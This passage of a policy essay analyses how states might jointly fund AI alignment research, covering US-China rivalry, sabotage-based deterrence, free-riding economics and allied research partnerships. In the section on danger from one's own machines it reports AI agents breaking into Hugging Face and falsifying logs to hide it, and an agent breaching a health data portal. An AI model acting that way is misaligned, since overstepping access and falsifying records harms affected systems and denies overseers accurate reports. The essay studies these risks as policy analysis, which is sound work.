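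Some of his objections would not apply to a research fund. The day before that briefing, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle SI", as Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. A fund that gives grants to scientists does not control anyone, which was one of Fox's reasons for proposing it. The September remark about not opening up is the real obstacle, because the fund's whole purpose is sharing.

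Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has given a more careful argument for seeking a lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that such a lead would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

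On this view, a lead gives American companies time for safety testing. If they are 12 months ahead, they can take six extra months to test a dangerous system and still finish first, which they couldn't do with a one-month lead. The argument gives people who worry about loss of control a reason to want export restrictions without requiring them to trust China. It also explains how Amodei could favour a lead but say in September 2026, as the Associated Press reports, that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up.

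A lead over China, however long, provides extra time for safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it, and Trump has treated the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. American companies also compete with each other, and a company that is 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American company. Amodei's argument therefore works only if the United States has both a comfortable lead and some way of making its own companies use it for safety, and export controls can only help with the lead.

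Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that he thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

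If McGuire is right, one might conclude that the United States should widen its lead until China gives up hope of catching up and becomes more willing to talk. That is possible, but a widening lead also gives the weaker side more to gain from shared research and the stronger side less, which makes the bargain more uneven. It may also frighten the weaker side into attacking data centres, the danger that Katzke and Futerman described.

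People who want a national lead can still support alignment research. They may even want to spend more on it than Fox proposed, since the leading country would be the first to run systems that nobody has learned to control. They would fund the research at home, keep some of the results secret, and share the rest when it suited them. A government that takes this position might therefore fund alignment research but see no reason to join a fund with its rival.

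### How the lead looks from Beijing

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for cooperation on the risks of AI, and also opposes using exclusive groups and technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' AI development. Some Chinese critics go further and suspect that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment, an effort to stop China from becoming a stronger power.

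The suspicion has some basis, because Washington often acts on guardrails and chip controls at the same time. On 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China. Four days later Trump announced the joint guardrails. At the same briefing, KJZZ reports, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling it none. A Chinese official could easily see these as parts of one policy, in which the guardrails restrain both countries and the chip rules restrain only China.

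A country that is behind in AI also has a particular reason to distrust limits on it, because if both sides stop where they are, the leader stays ahead. The Chinese government would be accepting second place in return for safety, and it would have to take the Americans' word that safety was the purpose.

This is a better argument against a moratorium than against a research fund. Shared research doesn't freeze either country's position, and the country that is behind will often learn more from it. But Beijing might worry about who runs the fund. If American scientists chose the projects, they might favour methods that work best on American chips, or ask Chinese laboratories to reveal more about their models than American laboratories revealed about theirs. China could guard against this by demanding an equal say in the grants, but that would make the fund less attractive to the United States,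 which would have to let Chinese officials help direct American money.

### Threats in place of joint research

If rivals will not work together, something else has to stop either from racing into danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that each side rely on the other's fear of sabotage.

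Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a state to have strong reasons to disable a rival's project that is close to superintelligence. The attacker could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that secretly spoil the model's training, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to win by racing ahead, and both have reason to hold back. Hendrycks et al. call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

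Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of attack will prevent the race, so that nobody has to carry it out. Deterrence appeals to realists because it doesn't require the two countries to share a budget, trust each other, or give each other anything useful.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful bid for superintelligence and loses 5 if a rival sabotages the bid. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, and an attack then has an 80% chance of working, the combined chance is 64%, so the state would go ahead.

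The main weakness of deterrence is that a decisive advance in AI may be hard to detect. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but this advance might be a software improvement that looks from outside like normal activity at a data centre. A government that misses it fails to deter anyone, while one that wrongly believes it has seen such an advance may attack a project that was no threat and provoke retaliation with physical weapons.

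Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply, in effect, that this situation already exists. Data centres are large and vulnerable, states already spy on each other's laboratories, and a government that fears domination will consider sabotage even without a written doctrine. They would therefore try to make the threat of sabotage safer. States could make clear in advance which projects would provoke a response and how that response would escalate. They could also build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so each side could see what the other was doing.

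This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the threat, but it brings back much of the cooperation that the strategy was meant to replace. Two governments can't make their warnings clear without talking, and inspections need verification methods that both accept. The Venice scientists wanted a joint fund to pay for such methods, among other things. The strategy also calls on states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, which it treats as an interest the United States and China share. Deterrence can discourage a rival from racing, but even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't show anyone how to control the systems that both sides already have.

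### Danger from one's own machines

The strongest objection to this view is that a lead in AI does not protect a country from a system that nobody controls, whether its own or someone else's. Being first may add to the danger, since the leader meets each new control problem before anyone else has had a chance to solve it.

Two incidents in 2026 fit the objection. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agents came from a company in the leading country, and that country's lead did not prevent the breaches. Neither incident came close to threatening a state, so they show only that AI systems can act beyond their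 makers' control, not whether that could become a catastrophe.

Such accidents are also a problem for deterrence. An escaped American AI agent that damaged a Chinese data centre would look much like the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, and Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a similar example, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The planned channel for reporting incidents should help, if the country whose agent escaped finds out in time and is willing to admit it.

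A realist has two answers. The first is that the lead gives the leader time to solve the problem at home, as Amodei hopes. That may protect the leader from its own systems, but a rival one year behind will build equally dangerous systems one year later, and their safety will depend on the methods the rival has by then. The second is that the leader can give its rival whatever methods of control are safe to disclose, as the United States once did with locks for nuclear weapons. This answer is stronger because the leader controls what it reveals. But a Chinese laboratory might hesitate to install safety software from Washington, and would probably trust a method more if its own scientists had helped to develop it.

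Grieco's formula can include the common danger. Suppose that, besides the gains of 3 and 5, each country gains a further 4 because the other's systems are less likely to escape. A's gain rises to 7 and B's to 9. The gap is still 2, so the programme is worth 7 − 2*k* to A, which now accepts if *k* is below 3.5. A government with a *k* of 2 would refuse the programme if it considered only its own laboratories, but accept it if it also counted the danger from its rival's. A government with a *k* of 4 would refuse in both cases.

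Nobody has measured *k* for Washington or Beijing, and it probably changes with the news. The extra 4 is just as hard to measure, and officials can more easily leave it out, because they see a rival's progress each time it releases a model.

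## The case that states will leave the bill to others

A joint fund could stay empty even if its members were not rivals. If *k* in Grieco's formula were zero, no government would mind what the others gained, but each would still be tempted to let the others pay. People who take this view accept that the shared interest exists but doubt that it will produce a budget.

### How far alignment research is a public good

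Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A stable climate is a public good. Ocean fish are not, because each catch leaves fewer for others, even though anyone can catch them. A satellite network can serve more users at little cost, but its owner can shut them out, so economists call it a club good.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies these conditions to AI. A published safety method meets both. Its protection also reaches people who never use it. If a method keeps an American system from escaping, Brazilians are safer too. Blomquist and her colleagues therefore expect too little spending on safety. A company pays the full cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit. The same is true of a government that pays for research,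 since other countries share the benefit.

The analogy fails in two ways. First, nobody can keep the benefits of a safer world from other countries, but a laboratory can keep an alignment method secret and a government can classify it. Blomquist and colleagues note that states may hold back safety tools to preserve an advantage, even if sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Second, some alignment research makes money. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, so a company that learns how to build one can recover its costs.

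Both exceptions reduce free-riding, since people are more willing to pay for something they can sell or keep to themselves. Free-riding is therefore worst for research that has no commercial use and whose results everyone can read, which is also the research that most needs a joint fund.

### Four states and one programme

Suppose a research programme costs 10 and would be worth 6 to each of four states. Together they would gain 24, so the programme is well worth having. But a state that paid for it alone would spend 10 to get 6, so none of them will fund it alone.

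If the four states split the cost, each pays 2.5 and comes out 3.5 ahead. But each state does better by keeping its money, whether or not the others pay. If the other three pay without it, it gets the full 6 for nothing, and if they don't pay, its own 2.5 achieves nothing. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, gives the rule that two allies are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the benefit to each is greater than the whole cost.

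As in any prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by not contributing, even if it trusts the others to contribute. A greater danger won't necessarily make states contribute either. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe they would all be better off avoiding.

The result changes if one state cares enough. If the programme is worth 12 to one of the four, that state will pay the whole 10 and still gain 2, while the others get 6 each for free. Free-riding therefore does not always leave a fund empty, but it may leave the fund too small. Suppose a second programme also costs 10 but is worth only 6 to the state that paid for the first and 3 to each of the others. It would be worth 15 to the four together, but no state will pay 10 for a benefit of 6 or less.

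Two large states may each wait for the other to pay. Suppose the programme costs 10 and is worth 12 to both the United States and China. Each gains 2 by paying alone, 7 if they split the cost, and 12 if the other pays. If they decide at the same moment, and neither has any reason to expect the other to give in, the standard prediction is that each pays with a probability of two in seven. At that probability, the other does equally well by paying or waiting. Neither pays about half the time. In practice, they could watch each other and step in later, so the more likely result is delay, which could still be serious if AI is advancing quickly.

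This weakens the earlier argument that $500 million a year could easily pay for itself, which assumed that the country's own payment made a catastrophe less likely. A government that thinks others will fund the research anyway may expect its own $500 million to add very little.

### Why the largest ally pays most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) used this reasoning to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. In their model, each ally adds military forces until one more unit costs more than it is worth to that ally. A large country has more to protect, so it values each unit more and buys more. Its forces also protect its small allies, which may then have more defence than they would have bought for themselves, and little reason to add to it.

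The figures for 1964 fit the model fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, the clearest exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, because it was also using its forces to hold on to its colonies.

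*Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years later, presents evidence against the theory and argues that it was still unclear what calling America's allies free riders meant. Even in the 1964 figures, every ally paid something. Denmark's 3.3% was a real sacrifice, though smaller than America's. So the NATO evidence suggests that contributions to an alignment fund would be uneven and probably too low, but it gives less reason to think that small states would pay nothing.

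In the model, a "large" state is one that puts a high value on the shared good, so a country with an average economy counts as large if its leaders are unusually worried. This may help explain why Britain, which has neither the biggest economy nor the biggest AI industry, launched the Alignment Project. It also gives governments that fear losing control of AI a reason to sound calmer than they are, because other states will expect a visibly frightened government to pay for the research.

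Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception to uneven sharing. In an all-out war or at a time of extreme insecurity, a country may want so much protection that it does not cut its own effort when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. If governments came to fear AI that much, each might keep funding research however much the others spent. Fox's "wake-up moment" could produce such fear, but the fear would have to last for years to support a research budget.

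Short of that, the large state has little power to make the others pay, because it would lose more than they would if it stopped contributing. Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that this conclusion disappointed his superiors, who had hoped for an argument that would get America's allies to contribute more. But he also thought that pressure from the biggest member worked better when the sums were small and that member could appeal to fairness. This is mildly encouraging for an alignment fund, since the $60 million a year that a $1 trillion economy would contribute under Fox's plan is tiny compared with a defence budget.

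### One discovery, many developers

The example so far has assumed that every contribution to research adds the same amount. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that public goods can work in other ways. Only the largest contribution counts for what he called best-shot goods, and only the smallest counts for weakest-link goods. He showed that contributions fall short by more for best-shot goods, and by less for weakest-link goods, than they do in the ordinary case where contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three types in experiments, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

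The economist Scott Barrett uses similar types in his book *Why Cooperate?*, but is more hopeful about goods that need a single best effort. His standard example is an asteroid heading for Earth. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that one country would gain enough from deflecting it to pay for the whole job, so the world would not need an agreement. The two views are compatible. If at least one country gains more than the cost, someone will probably act, as with the state that valued the programme at 12. If no country does, or if several do and each waits for another, nobody makes the effort. Anomaly (2009) describes this waiting in a review of Barrett's book in *Book Review*, saying that leaders would rather leave the cost to other countries that can afford it.

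Finding an alignment method is mostly a best-effort problem, because one team's success can serve everyone. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, put the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence in this class and thought that governments would probably make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing each other. Extra attempts are useful because, unlike in the asteroid case, nobody knows which one will succeed. If each independent project has a 20% chance of success, adding a second raises the chance of at least one success by 16 percentage points, to 36%, and adding a third raises it by only 13, to about 49%. A state that would have paid for the first project may therefore decide that those already under way are enough.

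Using the method is closer to a weakest-link problem. If three developers control their systems well and a fourth doesn't, the fourth can still cause the accident. Money spent on making the safest developer slightly safer therefore does less good than money spent on bringing the least safe one up to an ordinary standard.

Suppose each extra unit of care costs a developer 1, each unit of overall safety is worth 2 to it, and overall safety equals the lowest level of care among four developers. If the other three are at level 6, the fourth does best at level 6 too. Each unit less would save it 1 but lose it 2 in safety, and each unit more would cost it 1 without making anyone safer. Free-riding would leave a developer worse off, so this is an assurance game. The danger is that all four could just as easily settle at level 3, where the same reasoning applies.

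The problem gets worse if one developer cares little about overall safety. If each unit of safety is worth only 0.5 to that developer, it will take no care, and the others' efforts will be wasted. But an extra unit of care would leave it only 0.5 worse off, while each of the other three would gain 1 after covering the cost of its own extra care, so any one of them could gain by paying the careless developer to improve. Rich countries had a similar reason to support smallpox vaccination in poor ones, because they could stop using a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine at home only once the disease was gone everywhere. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. An added difficulty with AI is that a developer might stay careless in order to be paid.

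Alignment is not a pure weakest-link problem either, because a careless developer with a weak model cannot cause a catastrophe, and other countries' defences might contain an escaped system. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions do the most harm but higher ones still help. It finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on these goods, and that some of the arrangements are self-enforcing.

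For some of the work, each country's contribution adds to the total. Blomquist and colleagues put shared standards for assessing AI safety in this group, since many countries have to help develop and apply them. Records of AI accidents would fit too, because each country's reports make them more complete.

| Type of good | Part of alignment | Who should pay | What the money should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
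| Best effort | Finding a method that works | The states that gain most | Several promising attempts, wherever the best researchers are |
| Sum of efforts | Safety standards and accident records | Every state, in agreed shares | Steady work in many countries |
| Weakest link | Getting every capable developer to use the method | Careful states, on behalf of those that lag behind | Training, staff and tools for the least careful developers |

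A single global fund would have trouble doing all three jobs. If it gives grants on scientific merit, most of the money will go to countries that already have strong laboratories. That is a sensible way to find a method, but it does little for the weakest developer. American taxpayers may also object to paying to make a Chinese laboratory more careful, even though on this reasoning that could be the best use of their money.

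### Getting states to pay

Governments have several ways to discourage free-riding, and each works differently for alignment research.

One solution is a pledge that binds only if enough other states make it. In the four-state example, each state promises 2.5, and nobody pays unless the promises reach 10. A state that refuses now loses the programme and gets 0 instead of 3.5. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of slides on another article by Barrett, summarises his finding that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

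The pledge works only if the other states would let the programme fail when one refuses to pay. Three states could pay 3.33 each and still gain 2.67, and even two could pay 5 each and gain 1. A state that expects the rest to carry on without it can therefore refuse. The rest are more likely to carry on with alignment research because it has no natural minimum size. Unlike a half-built bridge, a research programme with half its funding may still produce something useful, so governments that had raised 8 of the 10 needed would probably lower the target and go ahead. Conditional pledges would suit a shared computing centre better than a stream of grants. They also have to work again at every renewal. A pledge that required both Washington and Beijing to pay would let either rival stop the whole fund.

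Matching rewards each contribution directly. In the example, a state that spends 1 on research gets back only 0.6, because it receives a quarter of the benefit. If a partner adds 1 for every 1 the state spends, the state gets back 1.2. Any match above about 0.67 for every 1 spent gives the state back more than it spends, and so a reason to contribute.

Governments could easily cheat on a matching agreement by relabelling money they already spend. Alignment research is defined so broadly that a ministry could count ordinary work on making software reliable. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a related practice, "safety-washing", in which people describe advances in AI capabilities as safety work. Matching also magnifies cuts. If a dispute with one partner led the United States to reduce its payment by $100 million under a one-for-one match, its partners would owe $100 million less, and researchers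 would lose $200 million.

A third method is to fix each country's share in advance. Olson and Zeckhauser describe a version that Thomas Schelling proposed for alliances, which leaves the total open. A country with a 10% share then knows that every dollar it pays brings nine from the others. In the four-state example, suppose the large state's share is 40% and the others pay 20% each. The second programme, which nobody would fund alone, now costs the large state 4 and brings it 6, while each small state pays 2 and gets 3, so all four should want it.

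NATO paid for shared depots and pipelines in roughly this way. Small allies paid a much larger share of that cost than of the alliance's other spending, and Norway's share, relative to its national income, was about seven times America's. But the comparison is imperfect because, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out, the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, so many small allies were also paying for something they would own.

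Setting each country's share does not ensure that the country pays it. At the United Nations, which assesses each member by formula, Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger economies did better at meeting their assessments. Agreeing on the shares is also hard, since nobody can measure what each country gains and each has reason to understate it. Even Fox's simple rule of 1% of R&D spending would produce complaints. If governments fund a similar proportion of R&D everywhere, South Korea would pay over seven times as much as India relative to the size of its economy.

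A large member can also leave. If a country with a 45% share withdrew, the others would have to raise their payments by about 82% to keep the total the same. Any fund that depends on the United States faces this risk. Club de Madrid's *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026) reports that the United States cut about $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025 and withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and a UN agreement on financing development.

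The last method is to reserve some benefits for countries that pay. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer instead penalised countries that stayed out. According to Anomaly, once enough countries had signed, it allowed trade sanctions against those that refused to comply, which dealt with both free-riding and the fear of acting alone. An alignment fund would more likely offer rewards. If the fund publishes everything, a state asked for 2.5 will refuse unless membership brings it something else worth more than 2.5. The same state gains 3.5 by joining if the fund shows its results only to members.

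Secrecy would therefore help raise money, but it could defeat the purpose of the research. A careless developer in a country that didn't pay would lack the safety method, and everyone would be exposed to the accident that followed, including the countries that did pay. The fund would do better to publish its safety methods and reserve other benefits for contributors, such as computing time, help from expert staff or a say in choosing projects. Fox's idea of offering access to advanced models fits this approach, but it would do little to attract China, which has its own models, and Washington would be reluctant to offer it American ones.

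Olson and Zeckhauser thought that alliances worked better when they gave individual members benefits of their own, even when those benefits came from members' private fears and quarrels. A government that joins an alignment fund to win grants for its universities may be a more dependable member than one that joins only out of concern for humanity, because it would lose the grants if it left.

### What AI companies already pay for

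One might object that the free-rider problem is smaller than it seems, because AI companies already fund alignment research. They need their products to follow instructions, and a serious accident could ruin them. If companies will fund the research anyway, governments have no costs to shift onto each other.

This is partly right. Suppose a project costs 10. If it would earn a company 12, the company will do it anyway, and a public grant would only save the company money. If it would earn the company 8 and be worth 24 to the four states, the company won't do it alone, but a subsidy of a little over 2 is enough. If it would earn the company 1, public money has to cover nearly all of it. The company's earnings are a poor guide to how much the research matters to everyone else, since a company can't lose more than it owns in a catastrophe.

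Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) draw a similar conclusion in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Because alignment has commercial as well as safety value, they suggest that governments and others acting in the public interest should support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. A fund that followed this advice might pay for research on controlling systems that nobody sells yet, or on whether one country can check another's safety claims, but it would not pay to make a chatbot more pleasant to use.

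Outsiders find it hard to tell which projects a company would do without help, because companies have reason to say they would not do them. Tax credits, which Fox mentions as one way to support companies' alignment research, can therefore subsidize research that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on such research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government gives up $22 million in tax to get $10 million of extra research. A credit only on spending above the old level would cost $2 million if the company responded in the same way, but someone would have to decide what counted as alignment research in the earlier year.

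Public money could also replace spending that would have come later. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that visible warning signs prompt companies and governments to spend more on safety. If charities fund research that removes the warning signs, they may only replace effort that others would have made. The essay makes an exception for ambitious attempts to solve alignment and for research on verifying treaties, because these hardly affect the warning signs. Both would suit a joint fund. The argument is less persuasive for other work if the first warning could itself be a catastrophe or if governments respond too slowly.

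Even companies that pay for safety research may keep the results to themselves. A company that finds a better way to control its systems makes its own customers safer, but its least careful competitor may never hear of the method. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as a global public good could make this worse, because companies that expect to have to share their results may invest less in getting them. A joint fund could instead buy the results. If a method cost a company 10 to develop, but keeping it secret is worth only 3 in sales, a payment slightly above 3 would be enough to get it published. Other developers could then use it without anyone paying for the research again.

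## The case for pooling among friendly states and exchanging results with rivals

How much a government worries about what a partner will gain, and doubts that the partner will pay, depends on who the partner is. Canada has little reason to fear a stronger Germany, and the two have shared costs in NATO for decades. Some people therefore think the common interest in controlling AI supports two bargains. Friendly states would pool their money. They would also trade a limited set of results with rivals, with each side paying for its own research.

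Grieco's formula shows why this might work. Take again the programme that gives one country 3 and its partner 5. If the two are friends, *k* might be 0.2, and the country that gains less would still value the programme at 2.6. If they are rivals and *k* is 2, that country would value it at −1 and refuse to join. But if the rivals only swap findings worth 1 to each, their gains are equal, so each would value the swap at 1 whatever *k* is.

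### An institute on an American campus

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, made an early plan for pooling. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, part of its 2021 final report, proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States, with Washington paying the start-up costs. The commission argued for the institute on the grounds that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone, though this rivalry also limited who could join.

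*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, published in May 2022 by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, sets out a design for a joint research institute hosted by an American university. Nine countries already worked closely enough with the United States to join early: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Members would contribute money, hardware, data or staff according to their resources. Their governments would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

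The research would range from basic AI to governance and would emphasize privacy, bias and democratic values more than loss of control. Little of it would be secret. Members would get the laboratory, fellowships and funded projects, but researchers would have to pass background checks and use approved computers.

Zhang and colleagues list comparable bodies, whose budgets are small. An American national AI institute received up to $4 million a year, about 1/900 of the annual fund Fox proposed. They also suggest an endowment like that of the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation. The two governments contributed equally to that endowment, and the interest pays for research. An endowment can outlast a change of government because no legislature has to renew it every year. But nobody had added to the foundation's endowment since 1984, and the foundation called the rising cost of research its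 greatest challenge. At a 4% return, an alignment fund would initially need $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year.

### A partnership led from Washington

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that allies build frontier AI together. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expected a single frontier training run (the computation that produces a new model) to cost $10–100 billion within a decade. The computing cluster for it would typically cost about ten times as much. He proposed that the United States, its allies and the large technology companies share the cost, starting with a pilot and committing more money with each generation of models.

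The allies he had in mind were the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as France and the Netherlands. Washington would probably consult them and then decide by itself. An ally that disliked a decision could object or leave. The clusters would be located in the United States and guarded by Americans. Allies could use the finished models online or, with enough security, through a licensed organization in their own country that held a copy.

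In this plan, safety research is part of building the models. The partnership would assess risks before training and test each model during and after training. Its lead over China would give it time to do so. Belfield compared private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and ranked the allied project first for safety and legitimacy but last for feasibility.

The feasibility of pooling depends partly on whether allies still want an American leader. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) calls for shared public institutions but observes that old alliances are fraying. At the G7 summit in June 2026, however, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

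Belfield wrote that if Washington shut its allies out, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy in a project of their own. He called this a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American defence.

### A partnership without the two leaders

A year later, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) made a project without the United States its main plan. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, and the lead drafter works at Oxford. The paper proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

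Members would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and could receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. The partnership would build frontier models, focusing particularly on reasoning, planning and trustworthiness. It would share findings regularly among members, who would decide whether outsiders could use the models. Because frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, the founding agreement would also have to specify who may have access to which information.

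The Blueprint gives these projections of what the leading projects will cost.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries splitting the 2028 cluster and one training run equally would pay about $2.7 billion each, before salaries and failed experiments. Fox's $3.6 billion a year would buy about a sixth of that cluster. The projections extrapolate from past trends and may be low, since the Blueprint cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Jointly building frontier AI is therefore a far bigger commitment than jointly funding only alignment research.

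### What members want besides safety

Members of such a partnership would gain benefits unrelated to preventing a catastrophe. One is access to models. According to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British safety institute that summer for the first time. Governments also want sovereignty, meaning they don't want to rely on systems that a foreign company or government can switch off. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build their own systems.

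Governments also hope for jobs, new companies and influence over AI rules. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has floated an international "technology stability board" to regulate AI models. A country with a share in a frontier model would have more influence in negotiations over such a body.

These motives could make the funding last longer. A finance minister who cancels alignment grants may hear complaints from a few hundred researchers. Closing a computing centre would also anger its staff, the companies that use it and the local town.

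Canada and Germany recently made a commitment that fits this argument. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that they pledged up to 150 million Canadian dollars and €100 million respectively to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by Bengio. LawZero aims to build AI that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Both countries also benefit at home, because the money will help pay for computing infrastructure built with two Canadian companies and a new office in Germany.

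Canada's share is about 150 times the $1 million it offered the British-led Alignment Project. Bengio's reputation may explain some of the difference, and neither government has yet had to renew its funding. Still, the difference is what one would expect if governments more readily fund research that also builds something in their own country.

The same motives can turn a fund away from alignment. About a month after the LawZero announcement, Canada offered the AI company Cohere more than ten times as much as it had promised LawZero, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. In return, Cohere promised at least 1,000 technical jobs and $1.7 billion of computing infrastructure. It also agreed to keep working with Canada's AI safety institute, but the investment is mainly for building and selling AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*,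 from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that countries such as Canada and Britain should pool resources to deploy AI, including in their armed forces.

A small share of a large budget could still help. If a partnership spent $20 billion a year and gave 5% to alignment, that $1 billion would be two and a half times Fox's estimate of current world spending. But if members then cut the budget by a quarter and the managers protected their main model, they could cancel all the alignment research and still have to cut another $4 billion elsewhere. The partnership would then continue without an alignment programme, having added one more developer to the race.

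Industrial benefits therefore do more to keep an institution open than to keep it working on alignment. Members could reduce the risk of it drifting to other work by reserving a fixed share of the budget for alignment research in the founding agreement and having an independent committee award the money, as the Stanford group proposed for its institute. The committee would need a strict definition of alignment to prevent safety-washing.

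### Leaving China out

A club of friendly states would leave out China, one of the two leading AI countries. An accident there could harm members even if they did everything right. The Chinese government might also see the club as an attempt to hold China back, and respond by speeding up its own programme.

Belfield replies that China would fear an allied project less than a purely American one. An American president could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI if several allies and companies had to agree to it. Partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of that information with Beijing.

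It is reasonable to compare Belfield's partnership with a purely American project, but many people in Beijing would compare it with no project at all. The partnership would get the best chips first, perhaps exclusively, and Belfield expects it to prolong China's exclusion from the frontier. He accepts that adversaries may feel threatened. Taiwan's membership alone would probably make Beijing hostile.

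The bridge-power plan leaves out both the United States and China, which should make it less alarming to Beijing. However, its members would still depend on American chips. Washington could supply them only on the condition that they keep China at a distance, and the partnership would then have trouble acting as a neutral party.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the broader option of a single global project, in which developers would no longer compete and could spend more of their effort on safety. Such a project might require more coordination than states have ever managed, and it could become much more powerful than any one member. Rivals are unlikely to join a global project if they cannot agree to fund research together.

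The objection is much weaker against a club that funds only alignment research and publishes its methods. China would lose nothing from this and could use the results. The problem comes mostly from combining alignment research with an attempt to build better AI than China has, as two of the three proposals do.

### Research that the leading companies ignore

Friendly states outside the United States can pay for excellent research but have no way to get it into the most powerful systems. By the Blueprint's count, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China had 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Researchers without frontier models may study weaknesses that the leading companies have already fixed, or propose methods that fail on larger systems.

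Abecassis and colleagues propose to solve this by building a frontier model. They argue that clever design can make up for some of the missing money, as it did for DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Pooling has already begun on a smaller scale. Canada has joined Europe's supercomputing network, so Canadian researchers can apply to use its machines.

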